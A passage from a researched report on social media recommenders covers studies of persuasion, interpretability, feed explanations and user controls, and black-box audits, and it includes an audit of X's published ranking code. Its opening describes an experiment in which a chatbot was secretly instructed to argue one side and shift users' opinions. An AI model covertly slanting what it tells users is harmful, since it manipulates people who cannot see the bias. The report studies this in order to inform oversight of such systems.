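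| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on an index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The changes are towards the side that the chatbot argued for. The hidden argument had so little effect partly because people seldom encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40 per cent had still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open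 conversation. Even these people mostly saw a few passing remarks, whereas the open chatbot spent a whole conversation on the subject.

The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of hiding the slant from the effect of how much argument people received. A second experiment by the same researchers gives a better idea of what a hidden slant can do when the subject comes up. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, after instructing it either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

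A feed chooses the subjects users see, so it can influence them without waiting for a relevant subject to come up. Political opinions among people who switched to X's ranked feed shifted by more than three times the effect of the hidden chatbot, measured in standard deviations, although the two studies asked about different opinions. The weak result for hidden chatbots is therefore little reassurance about feeds.

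Open persuasion had a strong effect, so an influence does not have to be hidden to work. But people may still be able to resist manipulation they know about. The open chatbot gave people arguments, which Susser and colleagues would call persuasion, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Nobody in the main experiment received the hidden treatment along with a warning about it. To find out whether disclosure protects people, researchers could give everyone the same slanted feed and tell a random half about the slant.

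Velez and colleagues point to a different benefit of openness. A company that wants to change many people's opinions would have to argue openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy its customers. Disclosure could similarly make companies reluctant to do things they would have to admit, even if few users read the admission.

### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

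*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can follow a model are better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people saw its formula, a weighted sum, and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two of the facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, or all eight.

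Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model than by adjusting its answer.

The more surprising result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see the $350,000 on their screens corrected the estimate less than those who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

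Information overload seems to be the reason. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the visible formula then became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw all eight numbers were the least able to guess what the model would predict, and their own estimates were the least accurate.

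In the first experiment, participants said they trusted the visible two-fact model slightly more than the hidden eight-fact one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in trust was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Unlike an apartment price, a feed has no correct answer to compare with the prediction, and people scrolling through it are not looking for mistakes. If a list of eight numbers distracted people, few would get much help from seeing a feed's value formula with hundreds of terms.

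The experiment with the unusual apartments suggests a more useful kind of disclosure. An app could tell users when their feed changes, for example that a user saw 40 videos about dieting this week and three in the same week last month. She could find this useful without knowing how the model works, and the company could produce the message whether the model was interpretable or opaque.

Interpretable models can still help people catch errors. The engineers who found faults in the data behind New York's manhole model were experts studying a system they worked with every day. Ordinary users lack the time and training to do this, so they may benefit from an interpretable recommender mainly because other people can examine it for them.

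### Explanations that make people feel informed

Most platforms give users short explanations behind a label such as "Why am I seeing this?" rather than a formula. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) used written scenarios to ask 120 people to judge explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms were telling them everything. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations higher, and this knowledge mattered more to their ratings than which platform an explanation came from or how it was written.

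These ratings show how people felt about the explanations, but not whether anyone could use one to predict what the feed would do next, which is closer to what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested. Someone can rate an explanation highly and still be unable to make that prediction. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites evidence that people can trust a system and find it transparent without reading its explanations, as long as they know that explanations are available.

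For *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and collected 210 labels, menus, settings and pages with information about how the platform makes decisions. The table shows how many appeared next to the post or advertisement in question, how many led to a record the user could check, and how many offered a way to challenge the decision.

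| Type of decision | Number found | Next to the item | Led to a record | Could be challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and similar decisions | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Of these items, 82 per cent helped people understand a decision, but only 14 per cent gave them anything to check it against. Explanations of ranking were the most common type, but they hardly ever appeared beside the post. A user typically needed two taps to reach an explanation in a menu, four to reach one in the settings and five to reach a page of documentation. The counts are a snapshot, because platforms often change their apps and show different versions to different people. They also give the same weight to a label that millions of people see every day and a page that almost nobody opens.

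Suppose a user taps for an explanation of a post and learns that she is seeing it because she has interacted with similar ones. This is probably true, but it is also true of nearly everything else in her feed. The explanation doesn't tell her which earlier posts counted or how much. She also has to take the platform's word that it describes what the model did, and ensuring that it does is a separate technical problem.

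An accurate explanation could still help a user understand herself, even if it does not help her resist influence. *Recommended Selves* argues that people learn who they are partly from what others recommend to them, and learn most when they know the reason for a recommendation. Someone whose mother doubts that medicine would suit him can ask her why, but a user who keeps seeing videos about burnout cannot ask her feed, and may conclude that she is burnt out. She would have less reason to think so if she knew that the app was showing her the videos because they were popular with other people in her profession. But a false explanation could leave her more mistaken about herself than no explanation.

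### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can also change what people choose. Halimeh and colleagues tested this with 529 people, who chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A large language model wrote an explanation for each item. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

- how the item matched their preferences
- the same, with plain facts about sustainability
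- the same facts, worded to put them in a particular light (framing)
- the same facts, with a statement about what other people do (a social norm)

Adding plain facts made people rate the explanations more highly but left their choices essentially unchanged. Framing raised the share of people who picked a sustainable option to 69 per cent, and the social norm raised it to 67 per cent. People in these groups found it easier to decide and were no less satisfied with their choices.

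The researchers had checked the explanations against the facts about each item, so even accurate wording can have this effect. They think the method respects people's autonomy because everyone kept the same options. Susser and colleagues would probably be less comfortable with it. They list framing and the tendency to follow the crowd among the biases that manipulators exploit, and a hotel guest is unlikely to know why a sentence about other guests is there. They also think manipulation does some harm even when it leads people towards a good end, because it interferes with how people decide.

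A shop could use the same method to sell whichever coffee earned it the most money. Platforms already test small changes to their formulas on live traffic, and nothing would stop them from testing the wording of explanations the same way. If they kept whichever wording got the most clicks, users would need protection from the explanations too.

Users may not be good at defending themselves against persuasive explanations. *Whom do Explanations Serve* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a music recommender in which participants were poor judges of which type of justification would persuade them most. In another experiment, researchers matched explanations to viewers' personalities and got them interested in films they had not wanted to watch.

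It is hard to say how large these effects would be among ordinary users. Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed 124 papers containing 158 user studies of explanations in recommenders, and found that the participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. Persuasion is also sometimes welcome, since a good explanation may get someone to try a film she ends up loving. But researchers who design explanations distinguish between helping people understand a recommendation and getting them to accept it, and a user who reads a one-sentence explanation cannot tell which goal its designer had.

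### Do "See less" and "Not interested" work?

A user who dislikes what she learns about her feed can try to change it. Facebook lets people mark advertising topics they want to see less of, and promises to show them fewer ads on those topics. In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested this promise with 201 Facebook users on two topics that can distress people, parenting and weight control.

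Participants shared eight advertisements from their feeds in the first round and seven in each of two later rounds, about a week apart. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a random half to mark "See less" for their topic, and 74 people did. This did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements they saw on it. "See less" was also less effective for some people whose age and sex made them likely targets, such as women aged 25 to 45 for parenting advertisements. Some of the people with the most reason to avoid a topic may therefore find it hardest to avoid.

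Facebook's explanations of its ads did not help users much. They did not show why users kept seeing ads on a topic they did not want, and most explanations for clearly local ads did not mention a specific location.

The test was small enough to miss a modest reduction. Half of the later advertisements appeared immediately after people pressed the button, although Facebook says only that the change will happen "soon". Castleman and Korolova also asked participants who saw no advertisements on their topic to visit the websites of companies that sell related products, which gave Facebook new evidence of their interest. The researchers did this on purpose because they think the control should work even for someone who still visits such sites.

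The researchers' explanation for the failure is that advertisers no longer have to name a category. Advertisers used to pick an audience by category, such as people interested in parenting, and the button switched off a category. Meta's newer tools let an AI system find the audience from what people have browsed and bought, and from the behaviour of similar people, so switching off a category may have little effect. The study did not compare the old system with the new one, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a control that users could understand lost most of its effect when the system became more capable.

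The results for ordinary posts are more encouraging. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports an audit of TikTok's feed. The researchers trained an account to like cooking videos and copied it to six devices. They kept watching cooking videos on two devices, showed a lack of interest only through behaviour on two, and explicitly told TikTok they were not interested on the other two. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed when they kept watching and 16 per cent when they showed a lack of interest only through behaviour. When they gave explicit feedback, the share was not significantly different from that on an account with no personalisation.

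TikTok's feed responded to the feedback, at least in a test with very few devices. Cooking is probably an easy case, though, because it is a clear topic that a model can recognise and the accounts had been built around it. A user may want fewer posts that make her angry or keep her up at night, and these could be about any topic.

Many people do not use such controls. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analysed data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, and found that about 29 per cent of users had given negative feedback on at least one video, although a typical user had watched thousands. The rest may have been content, or may have thought complaining would make no difference.

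The interviews in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) give some support to both explanations. The most common deliberate feedback was marking a post "Not interested", which 21 participants said they did. Some found that the platform responded slowly or ineffectively. One said that rejecting a run of similar posts brought up more unusual ones, making the feed more varied and encouraging people to spend longer on it. A control that works can therefore raise engagement, which gives platforms a commercial reason to build good controls, but they have less reason to build ones that help people leave.

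### Can a user tell whether a control worked?

A person who presses a button can usually judge its effect only from her own feed. This may be enough for a topic as common as cooking was in the TikTok audit, because a fall from about 30 videos in every 100 to 16 is fairly easy to notice.

Rarer topics are much harder to test. Suppose dieting posts make up 4 per cent of a user's feed, and pressing "Not interested" halves that. In the next 100 posts, she should expect to see two instead of four. But if the button did nothing, she would still see two or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. She could easily believe that a useless button had worked, or give up on a working one because she happened to see four dieting posts. An auditor who compared hundreds of accounts could tell whether the button worked.

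Platforms do little to make checking easier. Guo and Wei found that only 9 per cent of the items they collected stated how broadly a choice would apply or how long it would last. Without that information, a user does not know whether she has hidden one post, one author or a whole subject.

People may also press buttons that have no measurable effect on what they see. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that offers feedback buttons suited to the post on the screen and uses a large language model to act on the feedback. In an online test, the developers gave some users the buttons without the system behind them. Clicks on the controls rose by 3.3 per cent, but the quality of the feed did not improve significantly. The full system did reduce the number of posts that people marked as disliked. The buttons alone gave people only a sense of control, so counting clicks would have been a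 misleading way to judge whether they worked.

### Asking for a different feed in words

Several newer controls let people describe what they want to see. Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, lists one called "Your Algorithm" or "Dear Algo", which lets users name topics they want to see more or less of. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Meta launched the Threads version in February 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and states a request, which affects her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

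This is easier to use than a page of settings, and users know that a request lasts three days, which is more than they are told about how long most controls last. But Meta did not disclose how much weight a request has against the system's other signals, or what happens if two requests conflict. Requests are also public. That does no harm to someone who wants to avoid spoilers for a television series, but someone recovering from an eating disorder may not want to announce that she would like fewer posts about dieting, and she would have to repeat the announcement every three days.

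Controls of this kind need a capable system. To act on a request for fewer posts about dieting, a recommender has to detect the subject in videos that never use the word, and a nearest-neighbour method that uses only records of who watched what could not do this by itself. The full version of *Shape Your Feed* also relied on a language model to interpret what users meant. For people who want to control a feed in their own words, a simpler recommender could be worse.

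Some of the other controls on Meta's list set a rule, and others give the model a hint. Blocking an account, switching to a feed in time order, and hiding suggested posts whose captions contain a certain word all set rules. A user can check a rule, since a single post from a blocked account would show that it had failed. Choosing "Not interested" gives a hint. Meta says its recommendation systems take this feedback into account, but no single post could show that they do not.

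Rules are cruder than hints. Meta suggests that a vegetarian could hide posts with words such as "meat" and "steak". That would hide a steak recipe with one of those words in its caption, but also a post about a cauliflower "steak" that she might have enjoyed. It would let through a photograph of a roast with no caption. A capable model could get all three right, but if the roast still appeared, she would not know whether the model had misread the photograph or given her request too little weight.

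## Are simpler models easier to audit from outside?

People who cannot check a feed themselves could rely on an auditor. Most outside auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, as ordinary users do, but they can run many accounts and compare the results. If these black-box audits worked better on simple models, even users who never think about how their feed works would have a reason to prefer simple models.

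A mathematical result supports the idea that simpler models are easier to audit from outside, but only for a narrow kind of guarantee. When auditors study how a feed influences people over months, their main difficulties have little to do with the model's complexity.

### What an auditor can rule out

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that answer yes or no, such as one that decides whether to show someone a job advertisement. The auditor measures the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other group that does, so it lies between −1 and 1.

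The auditor knows which group each person belongs to. She also knows the class of models that the system's model comes from, such as decision trees of a certain depth, but not which model in the class it is. She queries the system about some people and records the answers. Several models in the class may fit those answers, and their parity gaps may differ. The largest difference is called the diameter:

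diameter = max |μ(h) − μ(h′)|

Here μ(h) is the parity gap of model h, and the maximum covers every pair of models in the class that fit the answers.

A small diameter gives the auditor a strong guarantee when the company later updates its model. She can repeat her queries, and if the answers are the same and the new model is in the same class, the parity gap cannot have changed by more than the diameter.

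### An example with eight users

An app has eight users, numbered in order of how many hours a week they spend on it. Users 1, 2, 4 and 6 belong to group A, and users 3, 5, 7 and 8 to group B. The auditor knows that the app shows a job advertisement to everyone above some number of hours, but she does not know the number.

Only nine rules are possible, since the cutoff can fall before user 1, between two neighbours or after user 8. She asks about user 5 and the answer is no, so it is also no for users 1 to 4. She then asks about user 7 and user 6, and the answer is yes for both, so the cutoff lies between users 5 and 6. One of the four people in group A sees the advertisement and two of the four in group B do, so the gap is exactly −0.25. With nine possible rules, she never needs more than four queries. To check next month that the rule hasn't changed, she only has to ask about users 5 and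 6.

Now suppose the model could give any of the 256 possible patterns of answers. The auditor asks about two people in each group and gets one yes and one no for each group. The true share of yeses in either group could be anything from a quarter to three quarters, so the gap between the groups could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of 1.0. Four queries would have been enough to identify the threshold rule.

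Godinot and colleagues prove a general formula for models that can fit any data:

diameter = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

In the example, the diameter is 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.0. It depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on whom she picks or what answers she gets. An answer about one person gives no information about anyone else, so no strategy can beat choosing people at random in the same proportions. To reduce the diameter to 0.1, she would have to query 95 per cent of each group. For a threshold rule, 20 queries would be enough even with a million users.

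The formula also applies when the auditor does not know the class of models, since she then has to allow for every possible pattern. A simple model gives her a better guarantee only if she knows that it is simple. *P2NIA* (2025), which proposes another audit method, objects that auditors cannot realistically know this in advance about a company that does not cooperate. Answers that fit a company's description of its model do not prove the description true, but queries can show that it is false. If user 3 gets a yes and user 5 gets a no, for example, the app is not using the threshold rule.

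### Models between the two extremes

Godinot and colleagues also study a model that memorises a limited number of people and returns a no for everyone else. The table shows how much the parity gap could still vary for the eight users, using their formula for this model and assuming that every query so far has returned a no.

| People queried in each group | Model can say yes to one person | To two people | To anyone |
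|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two queries in each group, a model that can memorise only two people leaves as much uncertainty as one that can memorise any number. In a larger simulation, with 1,000 people and 100 queries, the best choice of queries did no better than a random one once the model could memorise more than 70 per cent of the people.

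For real models, the researchers measured capacity, which is the range of patterns a class of models can fit. (Capability means how well a recommender performs.) They used a measure called Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, they label each person in a dataset by coin toss, find the model in the class that best matches the labels, and average the result over many rounds. Coin tosses have no pattern to learn, so a class can match them only by memorising. A class that always matches them perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores about 0.

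The tests used linear models, perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network), decision trees and boosted trees, which add up many small trees. The 500 versions covered a wide range of settings. The data recorded exam results for 395 students, re-offending among 6,172 defendants and the incomes of 22,268 people. In each case, the auditor queried the model about a random tenth of the people.

Model classes with higher capacity had larger diameters on all three datasets. On the exam and income data, the highest-capacity classes came close to the maximum diameter of 2. Linear models had very small diameters on the two larger datasets, but on the smallest, with only 395 students, even they could fit much of the data and became harder to audit.

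However, the versions that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, including those that used trees. On the two larger datasets, their diameters were near zero. This fits Rudin's argument that noisy data favours less complicated models. But accuracy is not a reliable sign that a model is easy to audit, because the most accurate version in a family was usually less than 1 per cent more accurate than the hardest one to audit.

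Capacity is also different from interpretability. A very deep decision tree can memorise a whole dataset, but a person could still trace how it reached any one answer.

### What simplicity could offer in a recommender

An auditor might benefit from the simple structure of EASE, the linear film recommender. For an account that has watched only one film, the model's scores are that film's row of weights. An auditor who could see the scores could therefore recover the entire model by using 20,108 such accounts, one for each film in the MovieLens data. She could then calculate its recommendations for any viewing history without running another test.

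With a neural network, she would also have to test combinations of films, and there are about 202 million pairs alone. But the shortcut for EASE would be hard to use on a live platform, because auditors see a list of items without their scores, and the company filters the list and often retrains the model.

### Estimates without guarantees

An auditor can still learn a lot about a model of unlimited capacity. If she queries the model about 1,000 randomly chosen people from each group, her estimate of the parity gap will usually be within 4.4 percentage points of the truth. This margin is the same for a threshold rule and a network with a billion parameters. But if each group has a million members, the diameter for an unrestricted model is still 1.998, so she has almost no guarantee about the next version's gap. She can deal with this by drawing a new sample after each update.

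Auditors still work this way with much newer systems. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers large language models used as classifiers. Its auditor estimates the parity gap from queries and calls the model fair if the estimate falls within a tolerance set by whoever commissioned the audit. If the tolerance is 5 points and the estimate is 3, a sample with a margin of error of 4.4 points can't settle whether the true gap is within the tolerance. Cutting the margin to 1 point could take about 19,000 people from each group.

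Demographic parity is a poor test for manipulation, though. A feed that exploited men and women equally would have a parity gap of zero. The theorem also does not cover preference shifts or ranked feeds. A feed produces a ranked list instead of a yes-or-no decision, and the list depends on everything the user has done before.

### What test accounts can show

Researchers often study feeds by creating test accounts, also called sock puppets, and recording what the platform shows them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than testing a classifier. What a platform shows an account depends on the account's history, which depends in turn on what the platform showed it earlier. There are far too many possible histories to try them all.

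The study ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. The accounts played 14 personas based on census and survey data. A language model read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account used both the ranked feed and the time-ordered one.

The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one.

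| Type of post | Share of time-ordered feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

All the increases are statistically significant, but the only significant decrease is the 17 per cent one. The average for toxic posts is misleading because the whole increase came from left-leaning accounts.

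The researchers also changed the age, gender or location that an account appeared to have, while keeping its persona the same. This made little difference on average across all personas. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in different directions. An audit that looked only at averages could miss unequal treatment of particular kinds of people.

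This method shows how a feed responds to a user's tastes, but it cannot show whether the feed changes those tastes over time, because the researchers wrote them into each account's instructions and kept them fixed. An account imitating a moderate would still have behaved like one after three weeks of angry posts, even if those posts would have made a real moderate more partisan. The accounts were also new, and X may treat established users differently.

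### How the design of test accounts changes the result

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that an audit's validity depends on many seemingly minor choices, each with its own drawbacks. *Auditing the audits* measures the effect of two such choices in a simulated version of Twitter, based on 16.7 million tweet views recorded by volunteers.

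One choice is how many accounts each test account follows. When simulated users followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the typical tweet was 2.8 hours old in the time-ordered feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. When they followed as many accounts as real users do, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. Auditors whose test accounts follow few people would therefore greatly underestimate how much ranking favours older tweets. The other choice is how far each account scrolls. The two feeds differed more in short sessions.

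Findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated audits from a few years earlier, which took about nine person-months. Watching videos had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier work had found that following a creator did. Some of the results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity between videos. When they later requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so the recommender may never have used them.

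Test accounts can give a false impression even of a model that is easy to follow. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated a nearest-neighbour recommender with political content ranging from far left to far right. When simulated users started with one far-right video and then picked at random from the recommendations, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. But when users chose according to their own tastes, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. An auditor whose accounts picked at random would have concluded that the system drew people towards extremes. Inspecting the model would not have corrected this mistake, because the false assumption was about how users choose.

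### Using real people's histories

Test accounts are more realistic if they copy real people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from it. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion.

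On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage for longer.

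This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were not more partisan than what these viewers chose for themselves, but weaker evidence about preference shifts. The researchers treated the difference between a person's viewing and the recommendations as the person's own preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so they might have missed a slow response by the system.

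Researchers can ask people to donate their data instead of imitating them. In the European Union, people have a legal right to request the records a platform holds about them. Donated records can cover months of real behaviour, but few people provide them. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 TikTok users to donate. Only 430 signed up, and 203 later dropped out. The people who remain may differ from other users, for instance by caring less about privacy. TikTok's records also left out how long people watched each video, so the researchers had to infer it.

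Donated records show what a person watched as her habits changed, but not what she would have come to like with a different feed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that research on TikTok had not yet connected changes in users over time to their recommendations. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to different feeds, collect their records and ask them every few months what they want to see. Gauthier and colleagues showed on X that outsiders can do the random assignment without the platform's help, if the platform offers a choice of feeds. The test would work equally well for interpretable and opaque models.

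### Checking answers against prior knowledge

An auditor can get more from her queries if she already knows some of the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has her own labelled dataset. She checks the parity gap in the system's answers and how often those answers are wrong. If they are wrong much more often than a good model's would be, she has reason to doubt that she is seeing the same system as ordinary users. The paper proves that this check is reliable only if the auditor keeps her dataset private.

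Tests of the method used between 100 and 5,000 queries. When the task was to recognise whether someone in a photo was smiling, more queries reduced to almost zero the amount of unfairness the check could miss. On harder tasks, some unfairness could still go unnoticed even with 5,000 queries. Good models make more mistakes on these tasks, so the auditor has to accept a wider range of answers as plausible.

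Recommenders are an especially hard case because nobody can say which video should come third in someone's feed. The method would suit fixed rules better than rankings. For instance, an auditor may have examples of posts that a platform's moderation rules clearly allow.

### The case for more access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Such access provides evidence about the system people use, and the auditor does not need to know what kind of model is inside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. Godinot and colleagues agree, because queries alone provide weak guarantees about high-capacity models.

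Morosini and colleagues point out that many of the patterns auditors look for result from what a system optimises, so asking for its source code would not reveal them. They suggest that regulators could run standard groups of simulated users to produce repeatable evidence. A frozen copy of the recommender would make this much easier. An auditor could give it two histories that differed by a single video, compare the results, and repeat the test as often as she liked, even if nobody could follow how the model worked.

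However, a frozen copy would not show how real people change. An auditor would learn more about that from the platform's own randomised experiments. She would need access to the results and the power to ask for longer experiments, since most are short.

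## What did the publication of X's recommender code reveal?

X is the only major social network to have published a large part of its recommender's code. It first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and has since published a rewritten system. Outsiders have learned which steps the system takes and, since August 2026, how much weight it gives each predicted action. They still cannot tell why it predicts that a particular person will reply to a particular post, because a large neural network makes that prediction.

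| Release | What X published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, updated in July | Most of the pipeline, with many hand-built signals; some weights in a separate file | Trained models, data, live settings |
| September 2025 | A large update linking the Grok language model to the feed | Grok's prompts, ranking models, live weights |
| January 2026 | A new, much shorter program built around one model | The trained model, the weights |
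| May 2026 | A small trained model that anyone can run | The full-size model, the weights |
| August 2026 | The live weights, the filters, the code that trains the model | Users' data |

### Hand-built signals in 2023

Recommenders rank posts using features, which are pieces of information about a post, its author or the viewer. By 2023, Twitter's engineers had designed many of these by hand. One such feature, TweepCred, gave each account a reputation score from 0 to 100 based on the network of who follows whom.

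Other rules changed the ranking directly. If an author had a blue tick, which anyone could buy with a subscription, the code multiplied the post's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone who read this rule could see that X was favouring paying customers and could object to it, although multiplying a score by 4 does not mean the post reaches four times as many people.

In the published weights, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the author of the original post responded to it. But these weights multiplied predictions from models that X had not released. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that "key parameters, feature sets, and model weights" were missing. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan noted that X had already updated the file of published weights once since releasing it.

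### A backwards walk through the 2025 code

The 2025 update added 65,319 lines of code, many of them to connect Grok, X's large language model, to the feed. When X switches this connection on, the system attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or low quality, and whether it leans left or right.

Bekavac and Mayer audited this version and published their results in November 2026. The code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they worked backwards. They first listed the parts that X had described as live or new. Then, starting from the code that assembles the finished feed, they looked for where it used each part and set aside any code that the feed never reached. They traced every signal back until they found its source or could follow it no further in the published code. Finally, they sorted the parts into four tiers.

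| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that scales reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in live use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another service for a result | The component that attaches Grok's labels |
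| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

To show how the tiers combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced how a reply by an author with a blue tick might reach someone who does not follow her. About 35 sources could supply the reply, and settings outside the code determine which ones run. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule that anyone can read in full. A service outside the release supplies the author's verification status, and a model outside the release predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code adds up the weighted predictions, then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With those default values, the reply keeps about 56 per cent of its score. An auditor can follow these steps but cannot calculate the score, because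 she has neither the predictions nor the weights.

The code names 30 weights and gives each a default value of 0.0, which X replaces when the system runs. With the defaults, the weighted sum for every post is zero. The code's limits on the weights reveal a little. For example, a predicted report can never raise a post's score. But 22 of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader cannot be sure whether X rewards or penalises those actions.

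### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer call a place where running code depends on something missing from the release a dead end. They found 13.

| Subject | Dead ends | A question that the missing material would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models and the scores fed into them | 4 | How much does a paid tick or a good reputation help? |
| Grok's labels | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "left"? |
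| Evergreen posts and videos | 2 | Who selects them, and by what criteria? |
| Weights and on/off switches | 2 | Which actions does X reward, and which parts are running? |
| Ticks other than the blue one | 1 | How does an account get one? |
| The row of videos in the feed | 1 | How does X choose and rank them? |

Some of these gaps are defensible, because spammers could stay just below X's exact spam thresholds if X published them. But the missing parts include those that most affect which posts people see and in what order.

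The audit could still test some of X's statements. According to a comment in the code, Grok's political label is only for "metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that used the label. They also found that the system can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it shows each user, although this logging is off by default. Test accounts could not have revealed the logging, because it isn't visible in the feed. The code doesn't show what X does with the records, if it keeps any.

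Reading the code can also lead people to false conclusions. X's release still included three older pipelines from 2023 that the 2025 feed no longer used. These files contained 36 references to settings that the release did not define. They looked like more dead ends, but the July 2023 version defined all 36. One group of settings controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A journalist who found those filters could easily have reported that X was suppressing its rivals' posts, even though the feed no longer used that code. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made this kind of error if they had not checked which code was reachable.

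They could not tell which settings X's live service was using or how often any rule took effect. They also did not examine the repository X opened in January 2026, so their counts of dead ends and missing weights apply only to the older code.

### A shorter program in 2026

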